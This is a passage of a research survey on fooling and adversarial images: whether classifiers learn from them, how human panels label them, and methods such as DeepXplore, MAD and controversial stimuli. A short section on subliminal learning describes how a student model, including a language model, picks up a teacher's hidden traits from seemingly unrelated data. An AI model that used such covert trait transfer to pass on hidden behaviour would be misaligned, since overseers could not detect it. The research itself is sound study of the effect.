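| Smallest convolutional network | 98.89% | 91.80% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.80% | 48.91% |
| Support vector machine | 94.04% | 39.71% |
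| Random forest | 92.12% | 23.20% |

The multilayer perceptron has no convolutions, and each of its units takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The larger convolutional network reached 94.5%, even though it used a different type of unit from the teacher and combined neighbouring values differently. Convolutions seem to have mattered more than matching the teacher's design exactly.

Visualisations are much less efficient than real data. The 60,000 images trained the same-design student to 95.5% accuracy, but 2,000 real digits were enough for 96.8%. Nikolaidis and colleagues also tried soft labels, which give the teacher's scores for all ten digits instead of only the winner. With 60,000 images and slightly varied confidence thresholds, soft labels raised the student's accuracy from 95.7% to 97.9%. The student therefore learned some of what it knew from the teacher's scores, which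 a panel member who sees only the picture doesn't get.

The researchers also tried the search that pushes images away from real data. A student with the same design still reached 94.3% when trained on these images. On CIFAR-10, the same change had lowered the copy's agreement with *h* from 89% to 75%, but the two results are only loosely comparable because the datasets differ.

All the students learned to label the visualisations, so the weak ones failed at applying what they had learned to real digits. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the support vector machine failed because its support vectors, which fix the boundary, may be very different for the visualisations and the real digits. The teacher's high-confidence regions include many places where no training digits lie, and the search may put images there while missing places where real digits lie.

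In their 2020 follow-up, Nikolaidis and colleagues add two possible reasons. Support vector machines and forests work directly from pixel values without building higher-level patterns, and a student with the teacher's design also shares the teacher's inductive bias. All of these are hypotheses, though they fit the order of the results.

The follow-up trained every student on manufactured digits with soft labels. A student with the teacher's design then labelled 98.64% of real digits correctly, compared with 81.06% for a network without convolutions, 39.96% for a support vector machine and 30.82% for a forest. In the same paper, a network without convolutions that had trained on real digits agreed with the teacher on only 39% of the manufactured ones. So a type of classifier that mostly fails to identify these images can still learn a lot from them.

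The researchers compared training on the visualisations with training on realistic digits from a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate real data. The realistic digits did better only for the student with the most layers removed, which reached 97.05% with them and 94.86% with the visualisations. A student with one layer fewer than the teacher reached 98.04% with the visualisations and 97.50% with the realistic digits.

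Unrealistic images aren't automatically useful either. A student trained on 1,000 visualisations reached 92.91% accuracy, while one trained on 1,000 images of random noise labelled by the teacher did far worse. The paper gives the noise result as 0.20, presumably meaning 20%, since 0.20% would be far below guessing. The search apparently adds something beyond the teacher's labels.

### Sleep recordings without the patients

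Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) wanted to create a dataset that outsiders could use to train apnoea detectors without being able to recognise the patients. They used overnight recordings from eight people, with a label for each minute, and split the people into two groups of four. Students trained on synthetic recordings were 89.5% accurate for one group and 86.1% for the other, compared with 92.5% and 86.7% with real recordings. The preprint's abstract gives 89.5% and 91.1% for the teachers, which doesn't match its results table.

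A separate network had learned to tell which team a recording came from. It was about 90% accurate on real recordings but only 56% and 59% accurate on manufactured ones, where guessing would give about 50%.

The follow-up applied the method to 438 patients and 241,350 minutes of recordings. The same-design student had a Cohen's kappa of 0.588 with manufactured data and 0.616 with real data. Nikolaidis and colleagues also added a privacy step to the search. While raising the apnoea detector's confidence, they pushed the output of a patient-identifying network towards each patient's share of the original data, so that an image would not identify any particular patient.

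They tested this with a simulated attacker trained on other recordings of the same people. The attacker's kappa for identifying the patient was 0.766 on real recordings, 0.251 on ordinary synthetic ones and 0.004 on synthetic ones made with the privacy step. Apnoea detection remained good, at 0.98, 0.903 and 0.968 respectively. Synthetic recordings have no true patient, so for these the researchers treated another network's answers as correct.

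The privacy evidence is weaker than the training evidence. Networks trained on real recordings couldn't identify people from manufactured ones, which is much like finding that a panel can't identify *h*'s labels. The digit experiments show that a classifier can fail that kind of test and still learn from the images, so an attacker might do better by manufacturing recordings from known patients and training on those. The researchers say they have no theoretical guarantee that the privacy step succeeds.

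### Predictive patterns that people miss

The Oslo results could be a peculiarity of activation maximisation, but networks also learn from images whose labels simply look wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written as *y* = −1 and *y* = 1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted small change δ to the image:

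$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the class, but a change to the image too small for people to notice can reverse that prediction.

To test whether such features are enough for learning, they slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a standard network assigned it a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. A person looking at the new training set would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". Networks trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs when the researchers chose the targets at random. When they gave each class a fixed target, for example labelling every dog "cat", accuracy was 43.7%. Training on the original photographs gave 95.3%.

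The lower figure, from fixed targets, is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from those labels what dogs visibly look like would call the dogs in the test photographs cats, so the correct answers must come from the small alterations. With random targets, some visible information can leak into the labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

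If the standard network is *h* and the panel consists of people, almost every altered photograph is a fooling example, because people still see the dog. But the images contain enough information to train a fairly good classifier. Similarity between student and teacher mattered here too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered so that a ResNet-50 would assign them fixed target classes. The designs that learned most from these images were also misled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

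*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are real and useful, and points out that the datasets with only such features come from supervised models. Even if the features are useful only to similarly trained networks, they would still be information that a human panel misses.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked pixels in photographs one at a time until only 5% were left, or about 51 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. At each step, they chose the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence in its prediction the least. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the masked images correctly, almost the same as for full photographs, while four people classified 19.2% correctly.

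Other networks did little better than the people. A twin of the first ResNet-18, trained from different starting weights, classified 25.8% of the first one's remnants correctly, and two other designs got 29.2% and 27.5%. Very few of these images would therefore have been hidden messages if the twin had been $h_s$. Yet new networks of the same design that trained on such remnants correctly labelled 95.0% of the remnants of test photographs, and training also worked across designs. Networks may therefore still be able to learn from an image that even a twin fails to identify.

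Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. I don't think the accuracy figure fully supports this, because the original network chose which pixels to keep in the test photographs too. It based that choice on its predicted class, not the true one, but a new network could still learn to infer the prediction from the pixels' positions. A ResNet-18 trained on images with a random 5% of pixels kept instead reached 51.3% accuracy. Sparse pixels do carry information about the class, since this is well above guessing, but some of the further rise to 95% may come from the original network's predictions.

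### Learning from pure noise

In the most extreme case, the training images contain no information about the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this case in 2025 in their work on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the MNIST version 100 times. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

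The students never saw a digit or a digit label, but they labelled 55.3% of real test digits correctly on average, with single runs between 26% and 76%. The explanation lies in the direction of the training steps. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs, $g_{\text{distill}}$, with the gradient that would improve digit recognition, $g_{\text{trait}}$. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of the steps. Whenever they did, the researchers could remove the shared part:

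$$\tilde{g}_{\text{distill}} = g_{\text{distill}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{distill}}, g_{\text{trait}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{trait}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{trait}}$$

With this correction, accuracy fell to 10.1%, the level of guessing. The fall is not very surprising, because the correction removes the part of each step that helps with digits. The student still matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, which is more informative because it shows that the student could do its assigned task equally well without learning digits.

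According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the two kinds of output have separate final weights but depend on the same earlier layers, so training on one kind changes the other. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same starting weights because otherwise their internal structures would differ too much for the signal to carry over. The Oslo students did not need the same starting weights. Some had a different design from the teacher, and the one trained on images pushed away from real data started from different weights.

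Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, especially in language models. There, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that favours cats may start to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. That can't explain the MNIST result, where the students adjust all their weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect in language models as a fixed shift in the model's internal values. In its test, an MNIST student that could learn only such shifts stayed near 10% accuracy, and the paper leaves the MNIST case unexplained.

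### Disagreement and information content

A panel's answers can contain information about *h*'s label even when the panel disagrees with *h*. Suppose every member outputs "bird" whenever *h* outputs "frog", "deer" whenever *h* outputs "bird", and so on through the list of labels. The fooling count is 100%, but anyone who knows the rule can recover *h*'s label from a single member's answer.

The published agreement rates set a minimum for how much the answers reveal. Identifying one of ten equally common labels takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, where a bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a classifier disagrees with *h* on a share *e* of the images, a result called Fano's inequality guarantees that its answers provide at least

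$$\log_2 10 - H(e) - e \log_2 9 \quad \text{bits per image,} \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

For the copy of the reference network on the first set, *e* is 0.11 and the minimum is 2.5 bits. For a person with the average disagreement of 0.72, the minimum is 0.18 bits. The person's true figure could be much higher if the wrong answers followed a pattern, but checking for one would require the individual labels.

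A high fooling count means that most panel members, with the training they already had, didn't choose *h*'s label. How often each classifier agrees with *h* may also be a rough guide to which ones will learn from the images. In the 2020 follow-up, the convolutional network agreed most with the teacher and was the best student, followed on both measures by the network without convolutions. The forest and the support vector machine were far behind on both, and each beat the other on one measure. Four types of classifier are too few to establish a rule, and Carter and colleagues' twins are a clear exception, since they failed on each other's remnants but could learn from them.

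Disagreement also doesn't show that an image contains a hidden but learnable pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks and found that training on them didn't produce a good classifier. To a person, those images would look just as mislabelled as the ones that trained a network to 63.3% accuracy, so a human panel would count close to 100% of both sets as fooling examples.

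## People as members of the panel

Definition 4.1 treats a person as a function from images to labels, the same as a network. A trained network fits that description because it gives the same image the same label every time. A person's answer can depend on how long they look, what they have seen before and what the researcher asks. There are at least three questions to choose from:

- What is this? The person answers in their own words.
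- Which of these labels fits best? The person picks from a list.
- Which label did the machine give? The person predicts the network's answer, whatever they see themselves.

The panel definition doesn't clearly separate labeling an input oneself from predicting *h*'s label. Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted to measure how hard it is for the panel to identify *h*'s decision, which sounds like prediction, but their formula compares *h*'s label with the label each member gives. The distinction doesn't matter for a network, which can only give its own label. But a person shown a lion that *h* labels an ostrich could label it a lion and still guess that *h* labeled it an ostrich.

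### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on several kinds of adversarial and fooling images in eight online experiments. They told people that a machine had labelled the pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its label. Only Experiment 3b asked "What is this?" instead, and people still had to pick from a list.

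Each experiment began with 200 people, except the last, which had 400. The numbers below exclude people who didn't finish or who clicked through too fast. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the machine more often than chance, and on how many images people did so. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate mean agreement, the average share of images on which a person matched the machine.

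| Experiment | Images | Options | People | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random other | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74.2% (50%) |
| 2 | Same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 61.6% (50%) |
| 3a | Same 48 | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% (2.1%) |
| 3b | Same 48 | All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10.0% (2.1%) |
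| 4 | 8 images of static | Which of the 8 images fits a given label | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29.0% (12.5%) |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | The nine digits other than the original | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16.0% (11.1%) |
| 6 | 22 photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random other | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73.5% (50%) |
| 7 | 106 altered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random other | 368 | 83% | 78% | 59.6% (50%) |

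The 88% in Experiment 3a and the 10.1% come from the same answers. Guessing among 48 labels gives one match in 48 on average, so a person with two matches counted as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on half of the images.

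A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), applied a stricter test to Experiment 1. It counted a person or an image only if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above chance. The share of people fell from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of images from 94% to 85.4%. Most people still did better than guessing, but their agreement was often slight, so Zhou and Firestone's phrase "surprisingly universal agreement" is too strong.

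Only Experiments 3a and 3b directly compare two questions, and the wording made almost no difference. That makes sense for fooling images, because people see no obvious object in them that they would name instead of the machine's label. The wording probably would matter for altered photographs. In Experiment 6, people saw pictures such as a daisy that the network had labelled a jaguar, and chose between "jaguar" and a random wrong label. For each of the 22 photographs, a majority preferred the machine's label, so the fooling count was 0%. If the question had been "What is this?" and "daisy" had been on the list, nearly everyone would presumably have chosen it, and the count would have been close to 100%.

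### The same images with two labels and with 48

Experiments 1 to 3 used the same 48 images and the same reference classifier, AlexNet, so their results can be converted into fooling counts. When given two options, most people rejected AlexNet's label for 3 images in Experiment 1 and 14 in Experiment 2.

With 48 options, the published averages imply that at least 39 of the 48 images are fooling examples. The average person in Experiment 3a matched the machine on 4.86 images, so the agreement rates of the 48 images add up to 4.86. For an image not to be a fooling example, at least half of the people must choose the machine's label, and at most nine images can have agreement rates that high if the total is 4.86. The average in Experiment 3b was 4.78, which gives the same minimum.

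| Options | Fooling count | Count if people guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and a random other | 6% | 50% |
| Machine's first and second choices | 29% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | At least 81% | Nearly 100% |

The count rises from 6% to at least 81% although the images and the network's labels stay the same. Each experiment had different participants, but with more than 160 in every group, that can hardly explain a gap this large. Only the experiments with 48 labels come close to Definition 4.1, which requires every member to choose from one fixed list *Y*.

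### Rival labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour or shape to rule out labels and then guessing among the rest. They tested this with ten of the 48 images and four labels per image. One group of 100 people chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and agreed with the machine on 49.8% of the images. Another 100 people chose between the machine's label and three that the researchers had picked because they also looked similar to the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the machine on 28.5% of the images, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had given its own label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including these alternatives.

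Agreement also depended on which images people saw. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. When the alternative labels were random, other people agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical images and below chance on the least typical ones, although the network was equally confident in both sets.

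In another experiment, 198 people labelled four kinds of fooling images, choosing from ten labels each time. Agreement was 26% for images made to fool ImageNet networks and close to the 10% chance level for those made to fool MNIST networks. For MNIST static, agreement didn't differ measurably from chance.

Dujmović and colleagues also made new images that look like static by following the gradient of an ImageNet network. People saw three of these at a time and had to pick the one that matched a class, with five real photographs of the class as a guide. They did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. People had done better than chance on all eight of Zhou and Firestone's static images. Those came from an evolutionary search, and Zhou and Firestone mention that a close look reveals a small object in each, often near the centre. Images that look like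 static may therefore differ in what people can find in them.

The last experiment is the most useful for comparing panels. It used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If the reference classifier is one of the networks that gave the shared label, at most one of the other nine disagrees, so none of the 20 images is a fooling example for those nine. When 100 people chose between the shared label and three similar ones, their average agreement with the networks was below 25%. More than half of the images must therefore be fooling examples for these people. If half or fewer were, at least half of the images would have agreement of 50% or more, and the average would be at least 25%.

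Dujmović and colleagues estimate about a 10% chance that a random person and a random network agree on one of these images. That estimate conflicts with their significance test, which implies an average of at least 14% and more likely a little over 20%. At either rate, the networks' nearly unanimous labels poorly predicted what people would choose. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks, so they were apparently responding to something in the pictures rather than choosing at random.

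### Firestone's answer

Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for the journal *eLife*, which published a long list of comments that are evidently his. His main objection is that the 2019 paper set out to refute the statement by Nguyen and colleagues that their images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and never claimed a high level of agreement. If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, he argues, the diet can't be totally ineffective, however little each person loses. He also reports that Nguyen conceded in a message to him and Zhou that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

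He also makes a good point about the rival labels. Because the researchers picked them by eye, they could find labels that other people would also prefer, so a drop in agreement was to be expected. He had the same complaint about the least typical images, which the researchers chose themselves for the draft. The published paper used the votes of 100 people instead. It also accepts that the 2019 measure is reasonable for testing whether agreement is above chance, though the draft had called it "statistically unsound".

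Firestone accepts that people performed at chance on the new static images, but suspects that human eyesight can't resolve the relevant detail. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason people and networks differ, because one algorithm produced both images that people could match to their labels and images that they couldn't. That argument works for the patterned images but is weaker for static, where the detail is much finer.

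I think Firestone is right about "totally unrecognizable", and Dujmović and colleagues are right that the agreement is low. A fooling count can't settle the dispute. If 40% of people, given 48 labels to choose from, pick the machine's label for an image, that is about 19 times the chance rate, but the image is still a fooling example because most people chose a different label.

### Short glimpses and small changes

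Viewing time can change a person's label for the same picture. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the photographs by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps to make ten networks give the wrong class. These networks had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

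Most people made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals: 29 of 35 for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. To check whether the alterations were only making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it. The upside-down alterations changed the two test networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images, and most people made fewer mistakes with them than with the original alterations.

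In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong options, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the networks' target class more than half of the time in all three groups.

Elsayed and colleagues kept the changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still name the original object. Under the definition, a person given 63 milliseconds therefore counts as a different classifier from the same person with no time limit. The person with the time limit may also fail the competence threshold, since people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs.

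A later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps. People saw two versions of one photograph, each altered towards a different class, and were asked which looked more like a named class, such as a cat. The photograph could show something unrelated, such as an omelette. With the smallest change, the 389 people in this experiment picked the version altered towards the named class on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%.

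The effect on people is real but tiny, and a fooling count based on labels would probably miss it. When people classified single altered photographs, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps. They would still say "omelette", so if the network said "cat", the photograph would be a fooling example for them.

With the two-version question, the size of the panel would determine how large the effect looked. If each person independently agreed with the network 52% of the time, a majority of five people would agree with it on 54% of trials, and a majority of 1,001 people on about 90%. Panel size is one reason 94% of the images in Zhou and Firestone's first experiment counted as matches when the average person matched the network on only 74%.

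### The five people in the Oslo experiment

These studies suggest several reasons to be cautious about the 81% and 89% that Nikolaidis and colleagues reported for five people. The description of the experiment leaves out how the question was worded and whether anyone could answer "can't tell".

The definition assumes that people must choose one of ten labels, so a match doesn't mean that the person recognised anything. The average agreement of 28% on the first set is what people would score if they narrowed the ten labels down to three or four and then guessed. It is also close to the 26% that Dujmović and colleagues found with ten labels, though their images came from a different search and dataset. The CIFAR-10 list includes similar labels, such as cat and dog, deer and horse, and car and truck, so a list of ten unrelated objects might have produced more agreement on equally strange pictures.

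An option to decline could have raised or lowered the counts. If everyone who didn't decline had kept their label, the option could only have lowered the 81% under Definition 4.1, which doesn't count refusals as disagreement, and could only have raised it under a rule that does.

The sample images people see beforehand may matter too. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, people did better on later trials. They saw all eight images every time, so part of the improvement may have come from ruling out images they had already used. But if people can learn to read such pictures, five people who practised on photographs would count a different number of fooling examples from five who practised on visualisations.

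### One set of answers, five counts

An invented example shows how much the response format matters. The reference classifier labels four pictures as frogs. Five people first describe each picture in their own words, then pick one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, adding a question mark if they are guessing. Both columns list the five people's answers in the same order.

| Picture | In their own words | From the list |
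|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves, leaves, leaves, nothing, bird | deer?, deer?, frog?, ship?, bird |
| 2 | moss, moss, moss, moss, frog | frog?, frog?, deer?, bird?, frog |
| 3 | bird, bird, bird, nothing, frog | bird, bird, bird, ship?, frog |
| 4 | toad, toad, toad, frog, nothing | frog, frog, frog, frog, bird? |

For forced choice, we ignore the question marks. To imitate a test that lets people abstain, we can replace every guess with "can't tell". For free naming, we use only the first column of answers, and the researcher has to decide which words mean the same as "frog".

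| Response format and rule | Fooling examples | Fooling count |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1 and 3 | 50% |
| Abstention, "can't tell" isn't a disagreement | 3 | 25% |
| Abstention, "can't tell" is a disagreement | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% |
| Free naming, only "frog" matches | All four | 100% |
| Free naming, "toad" also matches | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% |

Picture 2 isn't a fooling example under forced choice, because three people pick "frog", though two of them are guessing and had written "moss". Picture 4 is a fooling example only if the researcher counts "toad" as a wrong answer, even though the people who wrote it saw much the same thing as the network.

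Leaving out everyone who abstains would bring the count back to 50%, but picture 1 would then be a fooling example based on one person's vote. The free-naming rows also count words outside the list, such as "moss", as disagreements. Definition 4.1 does not count them, and under it the free-naming count falls to 25% if "toad" is accepted as a frog.

The best rule for collecting people's answers depends on the purpose. Forced choice makes people most like a ten-class network, which can't decline to answer either. Free naming better tests whether people recognise the picture without help. Allowing people to abstain comes closest to Zhang and colleagues' definition, in which the human judge can answer "unrecognisable".

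### What a report of a human count needs

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons. Rival labels that an experimenter picks by eye are an obvious place for it to enter. For other researchers to compare a human fooling count with their own, the report should state:

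- the exact question, and whether people gave their own label or predicted the machine's;
- the full list of labels, how the researchers chose it, and whether the true class of an altered photograph was on it;
- whether people could decline, and how refusals affected both the majority and the size of the panel;
- for free naming, which words counted as a match, and who decided;
- how long each image stayed visible, what people had practised on, and whether they got feedback;
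- how many people took part, and whom the researchers excluded;
- whether the images were a random sample of what the search produced or a selection;
- the count for ordinary photographs in the same format, and the count that guessing would give.

Publishing every person's answer to every image would be more useful than any single count, because others could then count by a different rule. Zhou and Firestone released their participants' answers, which let Dujmović and colleagues calculate the mean agreement.

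## Inputs chosen because classifiers disagree

Nikolaidis and colleagues made their images for one network and checked the panels' labels only afterwards. Other researchers search for disagreement directly, keeping an input only if two or more classifiers label it differently. The share of disagreements in such a collection is uninformative because the search has discarded everything else. These researchers instead report measures such as how easily the search succeeded or which classifier people agreed with.

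### Other networks in place of a true label

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted to find mistakes in neural networks without paying people to label test inputs. In *DeepXplore*, they borrowed a method from software engineering called differential testing, in which a tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigates any difference in the outputs.

Their program, also called DeepXplore, starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class *c*. It picks one network $F_j$ at random, then changes the input step by step to raise

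$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_u(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is network *k*'s confidence in class *c*. The first term keeps the other networks at their original label, and the second pushes $F_j$ away from it. The third raises the output of a unit *u* that no test input has activated yet, so that the tests exercise different parts of the networks. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms. The search stops when the networks assign different labels.

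The changes may be visible, but they must be realistic. For images, the program could make the whole picture brighter or darker, cover one patch, or add small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five kinds of data: digits, ImageNet photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 starting inputs, the program found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each ImageNet network and 2,000 for each Android network. It found fewer for digits (827 to 1,968) and PDF files (789 to 1,253). These counts measure how often the search succeeded, so they don't mean that the ImageNet networks mislabel 98% of photographs.

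Pei and colleagues also warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of a test's quality, because tiny changes to one disputed image can produce many more disagreements with the same cause. In one run on digits, including the term for unused units reduced the number of disagreements found from 871 to 776, but the images differed more from their starting points.

When the search works as intended on three networks, two keep the original label and one changes. Whether the image is then a fooling example depends on which network is the reference classifier *h*. If *h* is the network that changed, the image is a fooling example for the other two, because both give the image a different label from *h*. If *h* is one of the unchanged networks, only one of the two panel members disagrees with it, which isn't a majority.

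Pei and colleagues use a majority vote to decide which label is right, although DeepXplore doesn't need a majority to find a disagreement. They labelled 100 new digit images this way, added them to the 60,000 training digits and trained the networks for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added random or adversarial images. This is an easy test of voting, though, because the program had only brightened or darkened real digits, and its search is designed to keep most of the networks on their original label, which was nearly always correct.

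Voting can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues think such mistakes are unlikely because different teams usually build and train their networks independently. But in *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report that two networks of different designs, VGG16BN and ResNet34, gave the same wrong label to 42% of the unusually difficult photographs in ImageNet-A (3,149 of 7,500). The rate should be much lower on ordinary photographs, but a vote between these two networks would still be least reliable on the kind of input that testers most want to find.

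Disagreements between very similar networks are also hard to find. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit-recognition network with slightly altered versions of itself. When the training sets differed by one image, the program found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When the networks differed by one filter per layer, the average was 70 steps.

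No vote is needed if the tester already knows which network to trust. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled digits and another on a set in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This search identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits.

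### Photographs that best separate two classifiers

The maximum discrepancy competition, or MAD, uses people to settle the disagreements. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare classifiers on a huge collection of photographs while labelling only a few of them. For each pair of classifiers $f_i$ and $f_j$, they choose from a collection *D* the photograph on which the two labels are furthest apart:

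$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in D} d_w\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

The distance $d_w$ between two labels is the total weight of the links on the shortest path between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. Links near the top of the hierarchy weigh more. The distance from "drake" to "American coot", both water birds, is 0.0037, and the distance from "fountain" to "church" is 0.0859, about 23 times as large. In a fooling count, confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a dog with a watermelon.

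Wang and colleagues collected 168,000 photographs from Flickr for 200 ImageNet classes and compared eleven ImageNet classifiers in pairs. For each pair, they considered only photographs on which both classifiers had a confidence of at least 0.8. People judged 30 photographs for each of the 55 pairs, or 1,650 in total, and a larger collection would not have increased that number.

Five graduate students in computer vision judged whether each photograph contained the object the first classifier named and, separately, whether it contained the one the second named. A majority vote settled disagreements among the students.

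| People's verdict | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| One classifier right, the other wrong | 53.5% |
| Both right | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% |

So in nearly a third of these extreme disagreements, neither classifier had made a mistake. A photograph can show guacamole in a mortar, for example, and each classifier can name only one of the two. The panel definition would still count this as a disagreement. The share of such cases is probably different among ordinary disagreements, because the search favours labels with very different meanings, and two breed labels can't both be correct for a single dog.

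The questions may also have helped the classifiers. People only had to confirm or reject a suggested label, which is easier than naming the object or finding it among 1,000 classes. They might accept a label they would never have thought of themselves.

To rank the classifiers, Wang and colleagues calculate $a_{ij}$, the accuracy of $f_i$ on the 30 photographs chosen for its contest with $f_j$, and then the ratio $b_{ij} = a_{ij}/a_{ji}$. If one classifier is right on 20 photographs and the other on 10, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. The final scores $r_i$ satisfy

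$$r_i \propto \sum_j b_{ij}\, r_j$$

so doing well against a strong opponent counts for more than doing well against a weak one.

The ranking mostly agreed with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, though the ranks in their table give 0.87. PNASNet-5-Large moved the most, from third place to seventh. VGG16BN finished just ahead of ResNet101, although its ImageNet accuracy was lower (73.4% against 77.4%).

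They also found that the ranking hardly changed once they used more than 15 photographs per pair. But they compared each smaller selection with the full 30, which include the same photographs, so the comparison overstates how stable the ranking would be with new photographs. With only five judges and no repeat of the experiment, a difference of one place is weak evidence that one design is better.

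Wang and colleagues say that MAD ranks classifiers relative to each other and can't measure how good any of them is. MAD also assumes that the classifiers are reasonably good, much as the panel definition requires competent members.

### Images made to get opposite answers

Photographs of real objects may not contain the disagreements that would best distinguish two models, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, make new images that do. They wanted to know which networks best model human vision, and ordinary test images help little when all the networks label nearly all of them correctly.

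A controversial stimulus is an image that model A assigns to one class and model B to another, both with high confidence. The search maximises the score

$$c(x) = \min\big\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\; 1-p_A(y_b \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x),\; 1-p_B(y_a \mid x)\,\big\}$$

where $p_A(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains class $y_a$. The models have a separate output for each class, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. Suppose that model A gives an image 0.95 for "7" and 0.02 for "3", while model B gives it 0.10 for "7" and 0.90 for "3". The four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, so the score is 0.90. If both models gave 0.95 for "7", the last number would be 0.05 and the score could be no higher.

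The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient, as activation maximisation does. Golan and colleagues accept an image if its score reaches 0.75.

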